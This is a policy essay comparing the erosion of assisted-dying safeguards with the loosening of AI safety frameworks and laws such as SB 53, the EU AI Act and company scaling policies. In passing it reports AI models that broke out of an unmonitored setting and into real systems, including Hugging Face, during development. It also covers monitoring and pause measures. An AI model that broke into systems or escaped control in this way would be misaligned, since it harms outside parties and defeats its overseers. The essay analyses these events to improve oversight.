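The condition is weaker as a defence against the complaint. OpenAI published it on the day the company needed it, and admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. The same system card reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. It is not clear how much the Center's testers guided the model, so this does not prove that it was autonomous, but it should have made OpenAI less confident that it was not.

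*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who did not find the wording ambiguous at all. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Five months later, after the Hugging Face breach, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) returned to the dispute and mentioned no ruling or penalty. OpenAI's defence would have been harder to repeat by then, because the models in the breach had reportedly worked on their own for days.

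The case also exposed a gap in SB 53. A developer must publish and justify a material modification to its framework, but OpenAI presented the change as a clarification. If regulators accept that description, a developer can avoid these requirements by reinterpreting a rule to narrow it. Dutch review committees changed the meaning of "unbearable suffering" in a similar way, although they were independent of the doctors they reviewed.

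### Separate frameworks for legal purposes

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as the framework that California's SB 53 requires. On OpenAI's account, a breach of the Preparedness Framework is therefore no longer a breach of the framework that SB 53 makes binding.

OpenAI gives practical reasons for keeping two documents. The Preparedness Framework uses its own definition of severe harm, applies to models regardless of their training compute, and sometimes goes further than the law requires. The new document follows the legal definitions and also serves as the public summary of the framework that the EU's code of practice requires OpenAI to have.

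The legal framework's top level for cyberattacks, Tier 3, closely matches the Preparedness Framework's Critical level, but the legal framework has no equivalent of the Preparedness Framework's halt rule. It requires only that OpenAI judge the remaining risk "acceptable". When Astra approached the Critical level in August, California could not directly enforce the halt rule because it was only in the Preparedness Framework. The state's main remaining option would have been SB 53's ban on misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, but that ban excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

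The legal framework is stronger than the Preparedness Framework in two respects. It covers harmful manipulation, though it sets no levels for it yet, and the Preparedness Framework no longer tracks that risk. It also requires OpenAI to publish a justification for every material update, whereas the Preparedness Framework no longer requires a summary of the evidence for a change.

Anthropic had already done much the same. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher, who writes on behalf of the Midas Project, describes the framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. If so, Anthropic could drop its pause commitment in February 2026 without changing the document that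 the law made binding.

If any ambiguous sentence could lead to a lawsuit, a company's lawyers will want the enforceable document to promise as little as possible. A separate document at least lets the company keep a more ambitious policy. But this defeats much of the purpose of a law that relies on companies' own promises, because the law then doesn't cover the promises that matter most.

Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball's argument that SB 53 is right not to prescribe standards, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to choose good ones. She largely accepts this but replies that the companies should not choose them either. Her model is financial accounting, where an expert body writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. Auditing alone would not be enough, since a company would easily pass an audit against a framework with weak requirements.

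### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives developers less discretion. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, but can argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

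The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. This handles efficiency gains better than California's approach, where only the legislature can change the number. But it also makes erosion easier, because the Commission could use the same power to raise the threshold and free more models from the rules.

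Most leading developers have chosen to show compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its rules on changing a framework are stricter than SB 53's. A company must reassess its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that the company is not following it. Each update needs a changelog explaining what changed and why, and the company must send the unredacted text to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The framework must also stay at least "state of the art", and a company may not go ahead with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable.

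The Code shares the central weakness of the American laws, because the company still defines what is acceptable. But under the Code, a regulator sees the full text and can question it. The possible penalties are also much larger, at up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start imposing them in August 2026, so there has been little time to see whether it will.

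The EU has already delayed another part of the Act, the duties for "high-risk" systems. These duties depend on how people use a system, such as to screen job applicants, and not on its capabilities. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, or on 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

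The main argument for the delay was that the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. That is a reasonable case for more time, but it does not show that people can do without the protection in the meantime. Canada's parliament has also postponed a date more than once, so the new deadlines may not be final.

The same amendments made the Act stricter elsewhere. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI apps that create fake nude images of people without their consent, as well as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Legislators added a flat ban on a harm that voters could see but postponed costly duties whose benefits are harder to notice.

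### Outcome codes

In the codes below, a duty counts as "loosened before enactment" if it appeared in a bill but not in the resulting law. The compute presumption counts as "held" because its number has not changed, even though efficiency gains have reduced what it covers. The safeguard in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute counts as "loosened" because OpenAI's reading covers fewer models than the wording suggested. It would count as "held" if internal records showed that OpenAI had always applied the narrower reading.

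| Rule | Original form | Later position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: reports on models above 10²⁶ operations | Required by executive order, 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | Loosened |
| California: ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | In SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Absent from SB 53 | Loosened before enactment |
| California: independent audits | In SB 1047 and a draft of SB 53 | None | Loosened before enactment |
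| California: maximum penalty | $10 million in a draft of SB 53 | $1 million | Loosened before enactment |
| California: duty to follow a published framework | In SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Same in August 2026 | Held |
| OpenAI: misalignment safeguards for High cyber models | Apparently for any such model in wide internal use | Only with long-range autonomy | Loosened |
| New York: independent audits | In the bill of March 2025 | Gone by June 2025 | Loosened before enactment |
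| New York: ban on deploying models with unreasonable risk | In the Act as first signed | Removed in March 2026 | Loosened |
| New York: incident reports | Within 72 hours | Same, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Tightened |
| EU: presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations | Same in the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 | Held |
| EU: duties for high-risk systems | From August 2026 and August 2027 | From December 2027 and August 2028 | Deferred |
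| EU: AI apps that create fake nude images | No specific ban | Banned since December 2026 | Tightened |

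## What drove the changes

Most of the rules in these cases loosened, and the people who loosened them usually pointed to problems the rule caused rather than showing that its protection was unnecessary. For example, patients were dying before a waiting period ended, or a company expected careless rivals to overtake it. But no single cause explains all the cases. Canada dropped its requirement that death be foreseeable because of an equality argument, though that argument has not ended the country's exclusion of mental illness. Anthropic and OpenAI have both held back models since they weakened their rules about stopping.

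### The cases side by side

The table covers the most consequential rules from each case.

| Rule | Original form | Latest form | Outcome | Who changed it | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon: prognosis | Death within six months | Same | Held | – | – |
| Oregon: waiting period | 15 days | Exemption when death is near | Loosened | Legislature | Dying patients were in pain |
| Oregon: residency | Residents only | No residency rule | Loosened | Officials, then legislature | Settlement of a lawsuit |
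| Netherlands: unbearable suffering | Open terms | More weight on the patient's view | Loosened | Committees and doctors | Changed views on autonomy |
| Netherlands: medical cause | Required | Same | Held | – | – |
| Belgium: month's wait if death is not near | Required | Same | Held | – | – |
| Canada: foreseeable death | Required | Not required | Loosened | Quebec court, then Parliament | Liberty and equality |
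| Canada: reflection period | 10 days | None if death is foreseeable | Loosened | Parliament | It prolonged suffering |
| Canada: mental-illness exclusion | To end in March 2023 | To end in March 2027 | Deferred | Parliament | Health systems not ready |
| Victoria: prognosis | 6 months, or 12 if neurodegenerative | 12 months for all from 2027 | Loosened | Parliament | Access; consistency with other states |
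| England and Wales: judge's approval | In the 2024 bill | Panel; bill rejected | Replaced before enactment | Committee of MPs | Effect on the courts |
| Anthropic: no training or release without adequate safeguards | General commitment | Duty to delay in two situations | Loosened | Anthropic | Careless rivals would set the pace |
| Anthropic: ASL-3 deployment safeguards | Required at the threshold | In force | Held | – | – |
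| OpenAI: release of High models | Safeguards must bring the score to medium | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" risk | Replaced | OpenAI | Old test was flawed |
| OpenAI: development of Critical models | Safeguards must bring the score to high | Halt rule, partly applied | Loosened | OpenAI | Work that met new controls could go on |
| OpenAI: safeguards during development | Mainly security | Isolation, monitoring, staged reviews | Tightened | OpenAI | A breach and rising capabilities |
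| Google DeepMind: safeguards not ready | Hold, or add protocols | No mention of a hold | Loosened | Google DeepMind | No evidence offered |
| xAI: limit on lying | Below 50% on one test | Not applied to a coding model | Loosened | xAI | Model was meant for coding |
| US: reports on large models | Required | Revoked | Loosened | President | Barriers to innovation |
| California: independent audits | In two bills | None | Loosened before enactment | Legislature | Opponents' concerns |
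| New York: ban on deploying dangerous models | In the Act as first signed | Removed | Loosened | Governor and legislature | Consistency with California |
| EU: duties for high-risk systems | From August 2026 | From December 2027 | Deferred | EU legislators | Technical standards not ready |

The totals below include every rule coded in the individual cases, not only these 22.

| | Held | Loosened | Tightened | Replaced | Deferred | Total |
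|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted dying | 15 | 19 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 39 |
| AI | 6 | 33 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 54 |
| Both | 21 | 52 | 13 | 4 | 3 | 93 |

Eleven percent of the AI rules stayed the same, compared with 38% of the assisted-dying rules, even though most of the AI rules are far newer. About a fifth of the changes to AI rules tightened them, compared with an eighth of the changes to assisted-dying rules.

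These numbers are not rates of erosion, because the cases were selected deliberately, and a well-documented dispute is more likely to be selected than a law that nobody has changed. Every row also counts equally, so OpenAI's safety drills count as much as Anthropic's commitment to pause. The results also depend heavily on how the rows are divided. A single "held" row covers New Zealand's law and six Australian ones. Counting their 21 limits on prognosis, waiting, residency, doctors' expertise and who may raise the subject separately would raise the share of assisted-dying rules that held from 38% to 59% and lower the share that loosened from 49% to 32%.

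### Does eligibility ever narrow?

The best evidence for a ratchet, a rule that moves in only one direction, is the Nuffield Trust's finding that none of the 15 jurisdictions it reviewed had narrowed eligibility for assisted dying. Eligibility had widened notably in Canada, Belgium and the Netherlands.

This finding is weaker than it sounds. The review included only places where assisted dying was legal as of 2023, so it could not include repealed laws. Several of the laws were also new, such as Spain's and Queensland's from 2021, which left little time to narrow them. The sample of three countries is also small. If each had been equally likely to narrow or widen eligibility, there would still have been a one-in-eight chance that all three widened it.

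Some counter-examples fall outside the review's scope. Australia's federal parliament overturned the Northern Territory's law in 1997, and in 2026 British MPs rejected a bill they had earlier passed. Alberta has legislated against advance requests. Canada's Bill C-41 would slightly narrow eligibility for patients with both a physical and a mental illness.

Legislators add procedural safeguards more readily than they narrow eligibility. They often add them when a law covers people who are not dying. Austria makes these patients wait at least 12 weeks, compared with two weeks for the terminally ill, and Canada created its 90-day assessment for the same group. Oregon's 1999 amendments and Victoria's ban on relatives providing assisted dying are stronger counter-examples to erosion, because they added protection for patients who were already eligible.

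A one-way pattern suggests one-way pressure, at least on eligibility. People whom a criterion excludes can sue or lobby, and once they qualify, reversing the change would take the option away from a known group of patients. But this pressure would exist even if the first law had not caused the later ones, so a one-way pattern does not prove a slippery slope.

### Volokh's mechanisms

*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) defines a slippery slope as any situation where a decision you might like materially raises the chance that others will make one you oppose. Volokh cares less about whether people could draw a line between the two decisions than about whether they will. He describes several ways the first decision can lead to the second, most of which don't require anyone to reason badly.

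One is that the first step makes the second cheaper. Suppose 20% of voters oppose street cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it, but 30% of each of the last two groups would vote no because cameras cost too much. A proposal for cameras with face recognition would fail with 42% of the vote, while plain cameras would pass with 56%. Once the city has paid for the cameras, the objection about cost disappears, and adding face recognition passes with 60% even though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance.

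Experience makes a scheme easier to expand in the same way, because a government that has run a modest scheme can more credibly promise to run a larger one. Victoria fits this explanation. By 2025 it had trained doctors and a permit system in place, and a review had found the scheme working as intended. Its parliament then widened eligibility. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment does not fit, because the company acted when it expected the commitment to become harder to keep.

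An existing law can also change attitudes. Volokh, in *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, argues that people may take a rule's existence as a sign that its justification is sound, and then accept other proposals with the same justification. The Dutch record is consistent with this, since committees gave patients' own views more weight as euthanasia became familiar. But growing respect for patients' choices, van der Burg's common cause, would produce the same record. Oregon fits the argument poorly, because nearly three decades of legal assisted suicide have not led the state to accept lethal injection, although much of the justification is the same. Volokh adds that the effect depends on the justification people perceive, and many Oregonians may see their law as one for dying patients who act for themselves, not as a general endorsement of autonomy.

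Under equality rights, a judge may rule that allowing one practice while banning a similar one is discrimination, as happened in Truchon. The same reasoning supports ending Canada's exclusion for mental illness, yet Parliament has kept the exclusion since 2021. Volokh points out that this mechanism is weaker where judges defer to legislators, as American courts do on many equality claims. That may help explain why Oregon's six-month limit has survived. The state's residency rule, by contrast, was challenged under a stricter test, and officials settled.

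Small changes can add up because busy people ignore each one. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic called version 2.2 "a minor revision", though that version narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. It also described the changes in versions 2.1 and 3.1 as minor. Version 3.0 does not fit this pattern, because Anthropic removed its central promise in one step and people noticed. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* led with the dropped pledge, and a critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive".

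The last mechanism is a shift in power. Volokh's *Types of Political Power Slippery Slopes* gives the example of a change to voting rules that makes further changes easier. OpenAI's separate legal framework had a similar effect, because it left California with no direct way to object when the company applied its halt rule only partly to Astra. The order of events fits this mechanism, but nothing shows that the separate framework led to the partial application. Oregon again doesn't fit, because although legalisation could have strengthened the groups that wanted a broader law, the Act's supporters have not united behind one.

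Volokh's explanation of why many slippery slopes never happen fits Oregon better. Suppose 30% of voters want no law, 40% want a limited one and 30% want a broad one. The moderates can join those who want a broad law to pass a limited one, then join those who want no law to stop it from expanding. This works as long as voters who can't get their first choice still prefer the limited law to the opposite extreme. It also requires several groups with votes, whereas a company that can rewrite its own policy doesn't need a coalition.

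### Normalisation of deviance

Volokh explains how one decision leads to another. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how people inside an organisation come to accept departures from their own standards, which she called the normalisation of deviance. She examined the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C) because cold might damage the rubber seals in the boosters, and that the temperature at liftoff was 36°F (2°C).

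Vaughan found from the records that NASA had followed its usual procedure, though she had expected to find managers who had knowingly broken the rules. Engineers had seen problems with the seals on earlier flights and fixed them each time. Because the shuttle kept coming back, NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. In a passage quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she writes that engineers and managers developed a shared view that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong". AHRQ's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a US health agency's summary of her book, adds that knowledge was scattered among groups that kept it to themselves.

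Anthropic's first-year review of its policy fits this pattern in part. The company concluded that its lapses in testing had posed minimal risk and that its policies needed more flexibility, and it then relaxed some of the rules it had failed to follow. No model at the time was thought to be near the dangerous level, so the absence of harm was weak evidence of how much those rules would matter later. In Anthropic's favour, it published the lapses and said it would track compliance better, and a three-day delay is much less serious than a physical fault such as a cracked seal.

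OpenAI left the model in the Hugging Face breach unmonitored because it had underestimated the model, which is a forecasting error. On present evidence, the case doesn't fit the pattern Vaughan described in the Challenger disaster, in which people see repeated warnings and explain them away. It would fit if staff knew before July of many of the escapes that California alleges in its lawsuit and dismissed them.

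### Which drivers the two fields share

Volokh and Vaughan describe general mechanisms. The cases themselves point to more specific drivers, most of which appear in both fields.

| Driver | Assisted dying | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Equality claims in court | Truchon | None |
| Complaints from those the rule restrains | Patients and families in Victoria | Opponents of California's bill |
| Built-in reviews | Victoria, New Zealand | Anthropic's first-year review |
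| Open wording | "Unbearable" suffering | OpenAI's reading of its rule for GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Rivals' conduct | Weak: Victoria followed other states | Strong: Anthropic's pause commitment |
| Tests that cannot settle the question | "Irremediable" mental illness | Biology and AI research thresholds |
| Cost that appears only at the threshold | None | OpenAI's Astra |
| Incidents that lead to tightening | Rare | OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach |

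Complaints about access have changed who may provide assisted dying as well as who may receive it. The Nuffield Trust reports that Washington let physician assistants and advanced nurse practitioners assess patients, partly because advocates said rural patients struggled to find a doctor. Complaints about AI rules come mostly from the companies the rules would bind, which have more money to press their case than assisted-dying advocates do.

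The timing of a built-in review can matter as much as its scope. Victoria's review of its assisted-dying law came after five years, regardless of what had happened by then. In 2025 Anthropic promised to re-evaluate its capability thresholds whenever it upgraded to a new set of safeguards. This ensures the company has fresh evidence, but it also means reconsidering the limits just when they have started to burden the company.

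Competition differed most clearly in strength between the two fields, putting more pressure on AI companies than on legislatures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who said it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Victoria's parliament also cited its neighbours, but it would have lost very little by keeping a stricter law than Queensland's.

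Uncertainty about whether a test has been met can help keep a restriction in place or help loosen it, depending on what happens by default while the answer is unknown. In Canada, doubt about which psychiatric patients will recover has helped keep the exclusion in place, and doubt about the weapons threshold led Anthropic to turn on its ASL-3 safeguards. But Anthropic later cited the same ambiguity as a reason to replace its system of thresholds, since unclear results were a weak basis for asking other companies and governments to act. At OpenAI, doubt about whether Astra was Critical allowed some of the work to continue.

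### When the cost arrives

When an AI company promises to stop once its models reach some future capability, the promise imposes little burden until then. The burden then comes all at once and falls on the people who can change the rule. An assisted-dying safeguard excludes or delays patients from its first year, so legislators have some idea of its effects from the start.

Expecting a safety commitment to become burdensome can be enough to prompt a change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Anthropic employee who led the 2026 rewrite reports having pushed for the change for about a year. The effort therefore began in early 2025, some months before Anthropic first had to apply its ASL-3 safeguards, so the idea did not start as a response to the policy delaying a particular model.

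Restraint may also cost a company less than it fears. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced a six-week delay to its next model in November 2026 (Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026)). One day's share price is weak evidence, and investors may have taken a delay of only six weeks as a sign that nothing was seriously wrong. A longer delay would be a better test, and Amodei has said one is possible if he is not satisfied with progress by January (CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026)).

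### Incidents and better evidence

Visible failures have done the most to tighten AI rules. Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided one by one which could resume. It had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, but it now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This tightening was justified because the breach showed that the company had misjudged where the risk lay.

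The breach was probably not the only cause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters the new measures were part of a broader tightening as models improved. The warning about Astra also came within weeks of the breach. After OpenAI's disclosure, Axios reports, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests. If one company's disclosure leads others to look for the same problem, rivals can push each other towards more safety as well as less.

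Incidents have had less effect on assisted-dying laws than on AI safety frameworks. Parliament has not restored the reflection period despite the troubling deaths that Ontario's reviewers described. The main exception is the Chabot case, which led the Dutch Supreme Court to require that an independent doctor examine psychiatric patients. One reason for the difference may be that mistakes in assisted dying are harder to discover. If a doctor misses a patient's depression, there may be nobody who knows about the mistake after the patient dies, whereas a company that an AI model breaks into can complain, and the model's developer has a reputation to repair.

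Better evidence has also justified some loosening. The best example is Canada's waiver of final consent, which followed Audrey Parker's death, and another is OpenAI's replacement of its deployment test. In both cases the evidence concerned a specific fault in the rule, and the change targeted that fault. But removing Canada's reflection period for everyone whose death was foreseeable went much further than the evidence about suffering during the wait justified.

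Companies and legislatures can collect evidence before changing a safeguard. Anthropic said in advance how it would compare its internal method of finding jailbreaks with its bug bounty, then measured the method against bounties that ran from April to September before declaring the goal complete. A legislature could similarly test a shorter waiting period by first recording how many patients change their minds, and how many errors come to light, on each day of the existing period.

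## How far assisted dying is a guide to AI

Assisted-dying laws are a fair guide to AI rules that legislators write, but a poor one to rules that companies write for themselves. In both fields, precise limits in statutes have tended to keep their wording, while open-ended terms have drifted. But most differences between the fields make AI thresholds easier to loosen, and no assisted-dying law contains anything like a duty to stop work while competitors continue.

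### Where the two fields differ

The most important difference is who can change the rule. Anyone who wants Oregon to extend its six-month limit has to persuade both chambers of the legislature, or the voters. Anthropic and OpenAI can amend their own limits, and they are also the ones restricted when a limit applies, which makes loosening much more likely. Being able to amend its own rules also lets a company tighten them quickly, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach, so company rules should change more often than assisted-dying laws in both directions.

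An assisted death mainly affects a person who asked for it, and the usual argument for dropping a safeguard is that this person should decide. AI developers can't make that argument, because the people a model might help to kill never agreed to the risk. That should make AI thresholds harder to loosen, but probably only after something has gone wrong. Until then, the risk is spread thinly over everyone, while a few companies that can afford lobbyists bear the cost of a safeguard.

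Canadian patients could use their constitutional rights to challenge the rules that excluded them. Developers have no comparable right to train or release a model, so courts are less likely to strike down AI thresholds. Publication requirements may be an exception in the United States, where companies can argue that the government is forcing them to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court provisionally accepted that argument against parts of a California law requiring social media companies to report on their content moderation.

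The pace of change in AI makes loosening more likely. A six-month prognosis means much the same now as it did in 1997, but an AI test can be out of date within a year. Developers therefore have good reason to revise their rules often, and each revision is another chance to weaken them.

Harm is also harder to count with AI. Stelling and colleagues point out that older high-risk industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents, which is a bad plan if the accident could be global or irreversible. Suppose a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is about 90% without the safeguard and 95% with it, so five quiet years are almost no evidence that it works. Meanwhile, the company sees the burden of the safeguard every day. This makes loosening more likely, though the same lack of evidence makes it hard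 to show that the safeguard was unneeded. Assisted dying differs only partly, because officials there count deaths but not wrongful approvals.

Finally, Queensland gained nothing from Victoria's stricter law, whereas an AI company may gain customers when a rival delays a model. Amodei accepts that competition can cause a race to the bottom but argues that a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. Amodei has a stake in this argument, but Sam Altman did promise to give outside evaluators access to OpenAI after Anthropic had made the same promise. Such copying seems plausible for practices that are cheap and visible. A long pause is expensive, so competition probably still makes companies more likely to loosen their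 duties to pause.

### What to expect from each kind of rule

The expectations below assume that competition stays about as intense as it is now and that no new law overrides the companies' policies. They are based on the cases already described, so they can be tested only against later events.

| Kind of rule | Expectation | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical limit | Legislators keep the number while it covers less; companies drop or redefine theirs as models approach it | Legislators raise a compute threshold by 2028, or a developer keeps its number and definition after a model passes it |
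| Judgment-based threshold | The wording stays, but developers accept weaker evidence of safety | Evaluators compare successive safety reports and find equal or stronger evidence for later models |
| Pause duty | The developer narrows it before it applies, or applies it only in part | A developer halts capability training for three months under a written threshold while a rival continues |
| Evaluation interval | It lengthens, or the developer tests only after certain events | Most developers adopt a fixed interval and keep to it through 2028 |
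| Security standard | It tightens against outside attackers and loosens where it slows the company's own staff | A developer weakens its protection against outsiders, or tightens controls on senior staff without an incident |
| Disclosure duty | It holds, but companies redact more | A developer stops publishing its risk reports, or redacts less as its models approach a threshold |

The expectation about pause duties has the most support. OpenAI's halt in September and Anthropic's six-week delay count somewhat against it, but both were short and neither company was acting on a written capability threshold. If a law imposed the same duty on every developer, the duty would probably survive, and the companies would argue about whether a model had reached the threshold. OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how much can depend on when a model is found to have reached it.

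The prediction about security is the weakest. Companies have commercial reasons to stop thieves, whereas controls on insiders get in the way of their own researchers. But Google DeepMind's latest framework recommends more protection against insiders, which already counts against the insider half of the prediction.

### Making a threshold harder to loosen

One measure is to specify safeguards before any model needs them. Anthropic had described its ASL-3 protections in advance, and it turned them on when the time came. It never defined ASL-4, and OpenAI had published no detailed standard for Critical models when Astra approached that level. Those rules ended in withdrawal and dispute. This is weak evidence that early specification helps, since companies may find it easier to specify the safeguards that are easier to meet. Early specification can also commit a company to the wrong protection.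 A developer can reduce that risk by specifying the required result, such as the share of attacks that must fail, and leaving the method open.

Publishing a marked-up copy of every change, with reasons, takes much less work. Stelling and colleagues note that without a record of changes, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening. California's SB 53 already requires developers to justify material changes. But giving lengthy reasons did not stop Anthropic from withdrawing its pause commitment, and a marked-up copy won't show when a developer reinterprets wording that hasn't changed. The reasons would be more useful if they had to include evidence that the lost protection was unnecessary.

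Outside approval of amendments addresses the biggest difference between the two fields. Its main drawback is delay, which matters when a company needs to tighten a rule quickly. The company could avoid this by seeking approval only for changes that reduce protection, with the outsider deciding disputed cases. Bad rules would still last too long, because people would blame the approver for allowing a disaster but probably not for keeping a useless safeguard.

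A statutory minimum binds all competitors, so it can stop them from loosening their thresholds in response to one another, but it can also preserve mistakes. In 1958 the US Congress banned food additives that cause cancer in animals, whatever the dose. Chemists then learned to detect ever smaller traces, which extended the ban to negligible risks, and Congress did not exempt pesticide residues until 1996. An error that lasts 38 years would be intolerable in AI. Letting a regulator adjust the threshold avoids this problem, but companies can then lobby the regulator.

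Scheduled reviews can tighten a rule if reviewers must consider whether it protects people well enough. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality limits every five years, with advice from independent scientists. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that the agency may not consider the cost of compliance when it sets them. The agency cut its annual limit for fine particles from 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997 to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024. In Victoria's review of its assisted-dying law, by contrast, reviewers heard mostly about barriers to access. The comparison between air pollution and AI is imperfect, because researchers can estimate how many deaths air pollution causes. The agency has also missed review deadlines, and in 2025 it asked a court to throw out the 2024 limit.

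Independent evaluators can notice when a company's practice slips while its written rules stay the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is a safety lab that does such evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing is right. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* instead reviewed whole companies, which METR can do periodically without waiting for a release. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

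Access helps only if someone acts on what the evaluators find. Bank examiners have long had that kind of access, but the Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses and not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. Embedded evaluators also create a risk of leaks, and they may hesitate to criticise a company that can decline to invite them back.

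### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei's outline of November 2026 combines several of these measures. In June he had called for mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Under the November plan, government agencies, or third parties they license, would test frontier models, and the government could also block a model's training as well as its release, according to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026). Developers would assess the risks of each frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Parekh, a newsletter writer, thinks the plan comes close to requiring a licence to train models.

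The plan handles the two most important differences well. An agency would apply the thresholds, rather than the company that pays to meet them, and competitors in the United States would face the same rules. Chinese developers would not, so Amodei wants separate international coordination.

Amodei's proposal does less well on precision. He had considered limiting the computing power used for capabilities research, but he now prefers to block models that reach capability thresholds without matching safeguards, because this rewards companies for making their models safer. That is a good reason, but someone will have to judge whether the safeguards match, and this kind of judgment tends to drift. He also asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, which would help with drift too if the agency had to publish its reasons.

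The most precise part of the proposal is a waiting period before a developer can use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days for the law, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself, as Parekh reports. Acting alone, the company chose a much shorter wait than its chief executive thinks everyone should observe, which is a small example of the problem the law should solve.

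The plan had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Some people who use that phrase worry that Anthropic wants rules that smaller rivals can't afford, and others worry that the regulator would end up serving the companies it regulates.

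The worry about rivals has some support. Tests and resident evaluators cost money, and Anthropic has more of it than most. Scientific American reported that Anthropic made an earlier call for a pause days after confidentially filing to sell shares, and that sceptics saw such statements as business strategy. But the plan would restrict Anthropic early, because the company has already declared that its own AI research threshold is met. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably also ask Congress to override state laws and shield it from lawsuits. Parekh reports that Amodei wants states to be free to go further in most areas and opposes letting companies use compliance as a shield from liability.

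The more serious worry about erosion is that the companies could capture the regulator. Few people outside the leading companies know how to test frontier models, so an agency would probably recruit from those companies and depend on their data. It might then loosen thresholds for much the same reasons the companies do. This risk is a strong reason to make the agency publish its decisions and pay for its own tests, but it does little to justify leaving the thresholds with the companies, which already have the control they would gain by capturing a regulator.

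### OpenAI's shared limits

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their proposal on the same day as Amodei's. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or describe a penalty.

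Loosening a limit only after someone has demonstrated better safeguards would be justified, so Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, was too harsh when he called OpenAI's post a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". But if the developers judge whether the safeguards are better, they all gain from a generous answer. A shared limit can stop one company from undercutting the others, but the companies can still loosen it together.

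OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Researchers often use its logarithm, called loss. A threshold set in either measure would be hard to reinterpret because it would be a number.
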